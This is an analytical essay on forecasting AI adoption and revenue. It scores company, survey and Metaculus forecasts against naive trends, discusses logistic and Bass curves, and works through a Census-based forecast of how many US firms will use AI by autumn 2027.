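Company insiders can be too optimistic about adoption, even though they can see the sales pipeline, retention and unreleased products, which should help them forecast better than outsiders. OpenAI hoped ChatGPT would have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but The Information reported that it was still just short of that about seven months later.

The miss looks smaller when measured in users. ChatGPT had between 800 million and 900 million users at the end of 2025, so OpenAI's target was 11% to 25% too high. The target was also close to the trend. Weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million in October, according to The Next Web. Another three months at that pace would have taken them to about 1.02 billion, so extrapolating in October would also have given too high a forecast.

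OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 was also close to the trend. In October the company told investors it expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, mostly because of growth in its business products (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects a $70bn revenue run rate by year-end, Bloomberg reports*). Its run rate had risen from $13 billion to almost $50 billion in about 13 months, and three more months at that growth rate would have brought it to $68 billion. Quarterly revenue had also just risen nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

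OpenAI's run rate then stayed flat for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). It could still reach $70 billion, but it would need to grow 40% in December.

Anthropic has also underestimated its own revenue. It projected 2025 revenue of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *It’s Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI’s Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*. Its actual revenue was nearly $4.6 billion. For 2026, Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic projected growth of fourfold or less, to at most about $18 billion. Its revenue in the first nine months of that year was $33.2 billion.

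Whether a forecast is too high or too low may depend on its purpose. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI budgeted for roughly 2.2-fold growth in 2026, and OpenAI's run rate had risen about 2.5-fold by the end of November. OpenAI seems to have beaten its budget but fallen short of the forecast it gave investors during a funding round. A company has good reasons to budget cautiously and to give investors optimistic forecasts when raising money.

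### Public forecasts

The best-documented public forecast comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. In a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, it asked respondents to forecast the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

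Half of the 421 respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts were fairly accurate for four of five tests of AI ability, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. Knowing how capable models would become was apparently not enough to predict how much customers would pay for them.

One reason for the miss was old data. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) lists the figures that respondents saw, which included OpenAI's run rate from August 2024. The three companies' figures added up to $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Because log errors add up, they can show how much this mattered:

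- total error: ln(16 ÷ 30.4) = −0.64
- from the old starting figure: ln(4.7 ÷ 6.4) = −0.31
- from expecting 3.4-fold growth when it was 4.75-fold: ln(3.4 ÷ 4.75) = −0.33

About half of the error came from the starting figure, assuming respondents treated it as current. They also saw OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in 2025 revenue, which may have pulled their forecasts down.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey overall but did only slightly better on revenue, with a forecast of $17 billion. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra first blamed misreading the question as asking for the year's total revenue, which was close to $17 billion, instead of annualised December revenue. But Cotra concluded that the forecast had probably come from multiplying the survey's low starting figure, which would make the match with the year's total a coincidence.

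Nine people answered the same question in February 2025 on Metaculus, a forecasting website (*What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported…*, 2025). Their median forecast was $18.2 billion, with a middle range of $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion, and the outcome was well above the top of that range. The forecast on a version of the question that stayed open until the end of 2025 reached $29.8 billion, according to Metaculus. That forecast was very accurate, but by then forecasters could read most of the answer in the news.

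*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came closer. It predicted that the leading AI company would have a revenue run rate of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's was about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, which covered areas such as computing power and coding ability, was only about 65% as fast as predicted, but revenue was an exception. The scenario's figure for the leading company in 2026 is $55 billion, which Anthropic had passed by the end of July.

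The table compares these forecasts with naive ones. The last two columns show log errors.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Forecast's error | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' plans, share using AI in spring 2026 | 20% | 21% | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT weekly users at end of 2025 | 1 billion | 800–900 million | +0.11 to +0.22 | +0.13 to +0.24 |
| OpenAI, own run rate at end of 2026 | $70 billion | $50 billion (end of November) | +0.34 | +0.31 |
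| AI Digest survey, three companies at end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| Cotra, same question | $17 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Metaculus, same question | $18.2 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.51 | −0.42 |
| *AI 2027*, leading company at end of 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion | −0.11 | −0.06 |

None of the forecasts clearly beat the naive one. But for the three-company question, the naive forecast's errors depend on using the corrected starting figure. Applying the same growth rate to the $4.7 billion that respondents saw would have given under $15 billion, worse than any of the three forecasts. For that question, finding a current figure would have helped about as much as predicting growth correctly.

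Cotra's next median forecast is a combined run rate of $110 billion for the three companies on 31 December 2026, with a 60% chance of a figure between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI's $50 billion and Anthropic's last reported $65 billion already add up to $115 billion, so the median looks fairly good. Cotra called it a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times the 2025 figure. Fivefold growth would be about $150 billion, which is still possible if Anthropic has grown quickly since July.

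The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel could eventually provide better evidence about adoption itself, but it started only in June 2025 and has had little time to build up a record. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its third survey covered adoption and social impact, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Such surveys are also easy to misread. In the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), readers objected because the institute had presented experts' guesses about how a panel would later vote as the probabilities of different scenarios, and the institute changed the wording.

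### Fivefold revenue and flat adoption

Two signals diverged most sharply in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion in December 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, while the share of US firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% in the Census survey. If adoption had grown in proportion to Anthropic's revenue, about 90% of firms would have been using AI by May.

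One explanation is that existing users did much more with AI. A rough calculation suggests that new adopters could account for only a small part of Anthropic's extra $38 billion. The United States has around six million businesses with employees, so an increase of 2.5 percentage points in adoption is about 150,000 firms. Each would have to pay about $250,000 a year to account for the full amount. The median firm in Ramp's payment data spends less than $200 per employee a year on all its AI.

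Coding agents are the most likely source of that deeper use. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. A bank that already uses Claude could spend ten times as much on it without changing the Census share.

Anthropic may also have taken customers from other suppliers, but those from OpenAI could explain only a small part of its growth. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $27 billion a year. If its run rate had kept growing 3.4-fold a year from $20 billion in December, it would have reached about $32 billion by mid-May, or $5 billion more. Even if that whole $5 billion had gone to Anthropic, it would explain only about an eighth of Anthropic's growth, and some of the shortfall came from OpenAI losing its share of Microsoft's sales in April.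 Customers could also have switched from Google, but its API traffic was growing quickly too.

The third possibility is that adoption did spread but showed up late in the Census survey. Davis et al. note that respondents are typically not executives, so they may not know about all of their firm's AI use, but this would hide growth only if they were becoming less well informed. The survey questions also cover the previous two weeks, so there is no built-in delay. The share had reached 25.0% by 1 November. Even if it had already been that high by May, adoption would have grown by less than half while Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold.

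Ramp's index, which doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge of their firm, also rose by only about a quarter between November 2025 and September 2026. Deeper use therefore probably caused most of the gap between revenue and adoption, while switching and survey errors contributed less.

Revenue might still predict adoption with a delay, for example if smaller firms try AI after seeing large firms succeed with coding agents. The Census share started rising faster in August 2026, several months after Anthropic's revenue began to rise sharply. But Census had just replaced its sample of firms, which could have caused the change. This is the only such episode so far, and it doesn't settle whether revenue predicts later adoption.

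### How little the record can prove

Four of the seven rows in the table depend on how much OpenAI and its rivals were earning in December 2025, so the rows are not independent tests. If AI revenue had only doubled that year, all four forecasts would have been too high, and sceptics would have looked like the better forecasters. The other three rows cover one company's later revenue, its users and a single six-month change in adoption.

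The public record is also selective. Outsiders often learn about internal targets from leaks, and a target that a company misses or beats by a wide margin is more newsworthy than one it narrowly meets. Insiders may therefore be more accurate than the well-known examples suggest.

Changes in definitions have made other forecasts hard to test. Under the old Census question, 14% of firms expected to use AI, but nobody can properly score that forecast because Census no longer asks the question. After xAI bought the social network X, AI Digest had to estimate how much of the combined company's revenue came from AI. OpenAI's run rate from August 2025 may not be fully comparable with its latest one, because the latest no longer includes a contribution from Microsoft's sales.

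Every test also covers a period of growth. National adoption has not yet declined for long, so it is unknown whether falling downloads, unused seats or lower token counts would warn of a long decline.

Better evidence will take time. A signal no better than the naive forecast would still have a 1 in 32 chance of winning five independent comparisons in a row. Six-month forecasts of the Census share provide only two separate comparisons a year. Under the wording introduced in November 2025, the fifth comparison would finish in the second quarter of 2028, but Census has already renamed AI in the question and proposed further changes.

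## Combining the signals into a forecast

No published signal has clearly predicted AI adoption better than the assumption that growth will continue at its previous pace. A forecast should therefore start from the trend and depart from it only for a stated reason. The forecaster has to choose a curve to extend, then decide how much to adjust the result for firms' plans and company metrics.

### Three growth curves

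An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in every period:

use after *t* years = use today × e^(growth rate × *t*), or *y* = *y*₀ × e^(*gt*)

An exponential curve can describe growth in revenue or tokens for a few years, but it can't describe the share of firms using AI for long, because a share can't pass 100%.

A logistic curve looks like a stretched S. Growth is slow while there are few users to learn from, fastest at half the ceiling, and slow again when few potential users remain:

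share = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(start + speed × time)), or *p* = *K* ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted this curve to hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers adopted from the 1930s on. For each area he estimated when the seed began to spread, how fast it spread and what share of the corn land it would eventually cover. Profit explained much of the variation between areas, because seed companies entered the most promising markets first and farmers switched faster where they had more to gain.

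The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a third model in 1969. Some people adopt a product independently, for example because of an advertisement, and others copy people who already have it:

new adopters = (independent rate + copying rate × share who have adopted) × people who haven't

The number of new adopters each year is (*i* + *c* × *N*/*M*) × (*M* − *N*), where *i* is the rate of independent adoption, *c* is the strength of copying, *N* is the number of adopters so far and *M* is the eventual total. Suppose 20 of the 100 firms that will eventually adopt AI already use it, *i* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.4. Then (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.2) × 80 = 8 more firms adopt it the next year, about six of them by copying others. If no firm adopts independently, the model becomes a logistic curve.

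### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

The early part of an S-curve looks much the same whether it will level off at 40% or 100%. The Census Bureau's business survey shows the problem. Its first six results after the November 2025 wording change averaged 17.85%, and the latest six averaged 24.1%. Here are three logistic curves that pass through both points:

| Assumed ceiling | Halfway between the two points | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2031 |
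|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.0% | 31% | 40% |
| 60% | 20.9% | 33% | 56% |
| 100% | 20.8% | 34% | 79% |

Halfway through the data, the three curves differ by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the survey's random variation. The actual average then was about 20.2%, below all three curves, so growth has been speeding up and shows no sign yet of a ceiling. The choice of ceiling hardly affects a forecast one year ahead, but a five-year forecast depends almost entirely on it.

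Robert Dixon pointed out in 1980 that hybrid seed had gone on to cover nearly all corn land, even in states where Griliches had estimated a lower ceiling. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that fitting the Bass model by computer also tends to produce ceilings that are too low, often close to the last number observed.

Other evidence can at least rule out some ceilings for some groups. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already used AI last winter. But 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen, and a low ceiling among those firms would hold down the national share however many very large firms adopted AI.

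S-curves are even less suitable for depth. In 2008 Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito studied how much people in many countries used a wide range of technologies, not just how many had them, and found that logistic curves often fitted badly. A household can keep buying appliances for decades after it gets electricity. Use can also fall when something better arrives, but a logistic curve with a positive speed never turns down.

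### A worked forecast of breadth

The forecast is for the average share of US employer businesses that will say they use AI in the six Census surveys covering the twelve weeks ending 31 October 2027. That is one year after the latest survey Kent Applied lists. The starting point is the current six-survey average of 24.1%.

#### Extending the trend

Log-odds are a convenient way to extend a share. They are the natural logarithm of the share that uses AI divided by the share that doesn't:

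log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is a straight line in log-odds, so extending it takes only addition.

1. The first average: ln(0.1785 ÷ 0.8215) = −1.527.
2. The latest average: ln(0.241 ÷ 0.759) = −1.147.
3. The rise over the 40 weeks between them is 0.38, or 0.38 × 52/40 = 0.49 a year.
4. A year later: −1.147 + 0.49 = −0.657.
5. Back to a share: 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.657) = 34%.

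A straight line in percentage points gives a forecast of 32%, and an exponential curve gives nearly 36%. Over one year, the choice of curve therefore matters less than the growth rate.

The old survey series, which this calculation did not use, offers a check. Under the earlier wording, log-odds rose by about 0.45 in the year to September 2024 and 0.56 in the year after. The pace has been fairly steady at around half a unit a year, even though the percentages looked very different.

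Growth since the summer has been faster, but it is harder to measure because Census replaced its sample at the end of July. Comparing results from the same panel of firms within the new sample avoids this problem. Census surveys each panel every twelve weeks, so one panel produced the results for 26 July and 18 October, and another produced those for 9 August and 1 November. The share rose from 21.8% to 24.2% in the first panel and from 22.4% to 25.0% in the second. In log-odds, the average increase is 0.14 in twelve weeks, or 0.61 a year, which would bring the national share to about 37%.

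The sample change can't explain that growth, but two other things might. The U.S. Census Bureau renamed AI "super intelligence" between the two rounds. It also invites some firms by letter the first time and uses only email after that, and firms that answer email surveys may be more likely to use AI. It seems reasonable to weight the recent pace and the longer trend equally, which gives a rate of 0.55 a year.

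#### What firms say they will do

Firms' plans are worth including in the forecast because they cover the same population and measure nearly the same thing as the yardstick. They have also given early warning once. EIG noticed that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb faster in August 2024, about six months before actual use did. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that adoption had reached that level by the end of June.

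The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms about their plans in every survey, so a live forecast should use the newest answers. This example uses figures from December 2025 to May 2026, when 17% to 20% of firms used AI and 20% to 23% expected to within six months. Going from 20% to 23% adds 0.18 to the log-odds. In the longer questionnaire that Census ran over the winter, 18% used AI and 22% expected to, a log-odds difference of 0.25. If firms planned another increase of the same size for the following six months, the log-odds would rise by 0.36 to 0.50 over a year. The midpoint is 0.43, and the forecasts range from 31% to 34%.

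Firms' plans may underestimate AI use this time. In early May, no more than about 23% of firms expected to be using AI by early November, but 25.0% were. The new sample may explain some of that gap.

The trend and the plans have had similar errors, so weighting them equally gives (0.55 + 0.43) ÷ 2 = 0.49. This happens to match the pace since November 2025 and gives a central forecast of 34%.

#### How far company metrics should move it

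Among company data, payments come closest to measuring adoption. The share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI rose from 43.8% to 55.9% in the year to September 2026. Its percentage growth was slower than that of the Census share, but both rose by 0.49 a year in log-odds. These two very different groups of firms seem to be following similar curves from different starting points, which justifies slightly more confidence in the trend but not a change to it.

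Surveys of workers suggest slightly slower growth. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. The log-odds of use therefore rose at a rate of about 0.37 a year, which is within the range that firms' plans imply.

Doubling Copilot's seats again could leave the national share of firms using AI almost unchanged, because the largest contracts go to huge employers, and firms with at least 250 staff are only 0.9% of all firms. By Willison's average, 40.7% of these larger firms already used AI in October. If all the others adopted it by autumn 2027, the national share would rise by 0.9% × 59.3%, or about half a percentage point.

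Revenue and tokens shouldn't change the central forecast, because both can multiply while the share of firms using AI barely changes. Revenue might lead adoption, but the recent pace of adoption already includes any such effect so far, so adjusting for revenue would count it twice.

#### The range

A forecast needs a range as well as a central value. The error sizes below are judgements about what is typical over a year. The first is a little larger than the spread among the growth rates above.

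| Source of error | In log-odds | In percentage points, near 34% |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption speeds up or slows down | 0.12 | 2.7 |
| Further changes to the questions | 0.12 | 2.7 |
| Census replaces its sample in summer 2027 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Chance variation in the six-survey averages | 0.03 | 0.7 |

If these errors are independent, their combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.18. An 80% range extends about 1.28 times that, or 0.23, on each side. Growth would then be between 0.26 and 0.72, which gives a range of 29% to 39%.

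Changes to the questions account for about 45% of the variance, as much as changes in the pace of adoption. The new name for AI caused no obvious break, but Census's planned additions could. Learn Laws reports that Census plans to add three questions to the regular survey, on generative AI and on AI's effects on staffing, which only firms that say they use AI would have to answer. People who fill in the same survey repeatedly sometimes learn to say no to a question that leads to more questions, and these firms get the survey four or five times.

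### A forecast of depth for the same year

Suppose we instead want to forecast how much more paid AI use OpenAI and Anthropic will sell in the third quarter of 2027 than a year earlier. Revenue is the best starting point because it covers what customers bought and is available for both companies for the same quarter. The two companies together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

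The growth rate is much harder to choose than it was for firms. Anthropic's sales seem to have grown by about 4% a month after July, which would multiply revenue by 1.6 over a year. The two companies' combined run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.6-fold in 2025. A forecaster who thinks the slowdown is real but partly temporary might take the geometric mean of 1.6 and 3.1, which is 2.2.

Prices come next. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts lowered what customers paid by about 3% in one quarter. Four such quarters would leave prices at 0.97⁴, or 89% of their starting level:

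growth in paid use = 2.2 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 2.5

Revenue growth of 2.5% a month would give about 1.5 instead, and a repeat of 2025 would give about 5. An 80% range of 1.5 to 5 seems fair. It is proportionally far wider than the range for firms because spending growth has varied much more than adoption growth. Forecasting completed tasks also requires dividing by the rise in tokens per task, which would lower the result and widen the range further.

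User counts get little weight in this forecast. ChatGPT's weekly users have been growing by about 40% a year, but using that rate would assume that nobody will use or spend more than they do now. User counts still help forecast revenue from consumer subscriptions, but they would add almost nothing to a forecast for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from usage.

Hours are an independent check on depth. Nordqvist reports that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all US work hours in May 2026. If users work average hours, that is about 14% of their own work time, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week. Hours can't grow 2.5-fold every year for long, but paid use can, because agents can run without adding to anyone's work hours.

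### Rules for combining and updating

Forecasters can combine growth rates from different sources but shouldn't combine levels. Averaging Ramp's 55.9% with the Census Bureau's 24.1% gives 40%, which describes neither Ramp's customers nor American firms in general. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) makes the same point about mixing these two figures with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI.

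Two metrics that rise because of the same launch are close to one piece of evidence. Early in 2026 Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in a quarter, and FRED Blog notes that the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic also accelerated sharply. Better coding agents probably drove both. If two signals have the same typical error *e* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average is:

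*e* × √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2)

Averaging two signals cuts the error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by less than 3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Agreement between two signals with such highly correlated errors is therefore little reason to narrow the forecast range.

Signals with smaller past errors should get more weight. A standard rule, from J. M. Bates and Clive Granger's 1969 work, makes each signal's weight proportional to one divided by its squared error. Firms' plans were off by 0.05 in the last comparison and the naive forecast by 0.07, so plans would get 66% of the weight. One comparison is too few to justify such a precise weight, and equal weights are safer until there are perhaps ten comparisons. Highfill and Samuels also want a longer series before concluding that firms have become better at predicting their own use.

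The forecast range should widen on the day a definition change is announced, before anyone knows which way the results will move. It can narrow again once six surveys under the new wording are available and another source, such as Ramp's index, shows no matching jump.

The forecaster should also write down what news would change the forecast, and by how much. At a pace of 0.49, the six-survey average for the twelve weeks ending 24 January 2027 should be about 26.2%. One reasonable rule is to average the old growth rate with the one just observed and extend the result over the remaining 40 weeks. The updates would then be:

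| Average to 24 January 2027 | Growth rate observed | New growth rate | New forecast for autumn 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0% | 0.21 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 26.2% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 34% |
| 27.5% | 0.77 | 0.63 | 38% |

The list should also include news to ignore, which for this question means a new ChatGPT milestone, a higher run rate from a funding round, or another bank buying 100,000 seats. All three are likely to happen in 2027 whether the share of firms using AI ends up at 30% or 38%. A drop in the share of firms planning to use AI would justify revising the forecast, since plans make up half of it.

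### Common failures and how to spot them

Most of these mistakes leave traces before the final result is known.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Estimating a ceiling too early | The estimated ceiling rises with nearly every new survey |
| Treating a launch spike as a trend | Forecasts made just after the launch all turn out too high |
| Using depth to forecast breadth | The forecast implies that almost every firm will soon use AI |
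| Using breadth to forecast depth | Revenue and tokens keep coming in above the forecast while user counts match it |
| Comparing across a change of wording | One survey jumps and no other source does |
| Starting from an old figure | The forecast is already wrong on the day it is published |
| Counting one launch several times | The range narrows with each added metric, but the errors don't shrink |
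| Setting ranges too narrow | Clearly more than one in five results fall outside the 80% ranges |
| Explaining away bad news | The reasons for a miss appear only after the miss |

The last of these is the hardest to notice in one's own work. A forecaster could attribute any result in the January table to the new name for AI, the new sample or a quiet holiday season. Writing the rule in December at least makes it obvious when the forecaster has stopped following it.
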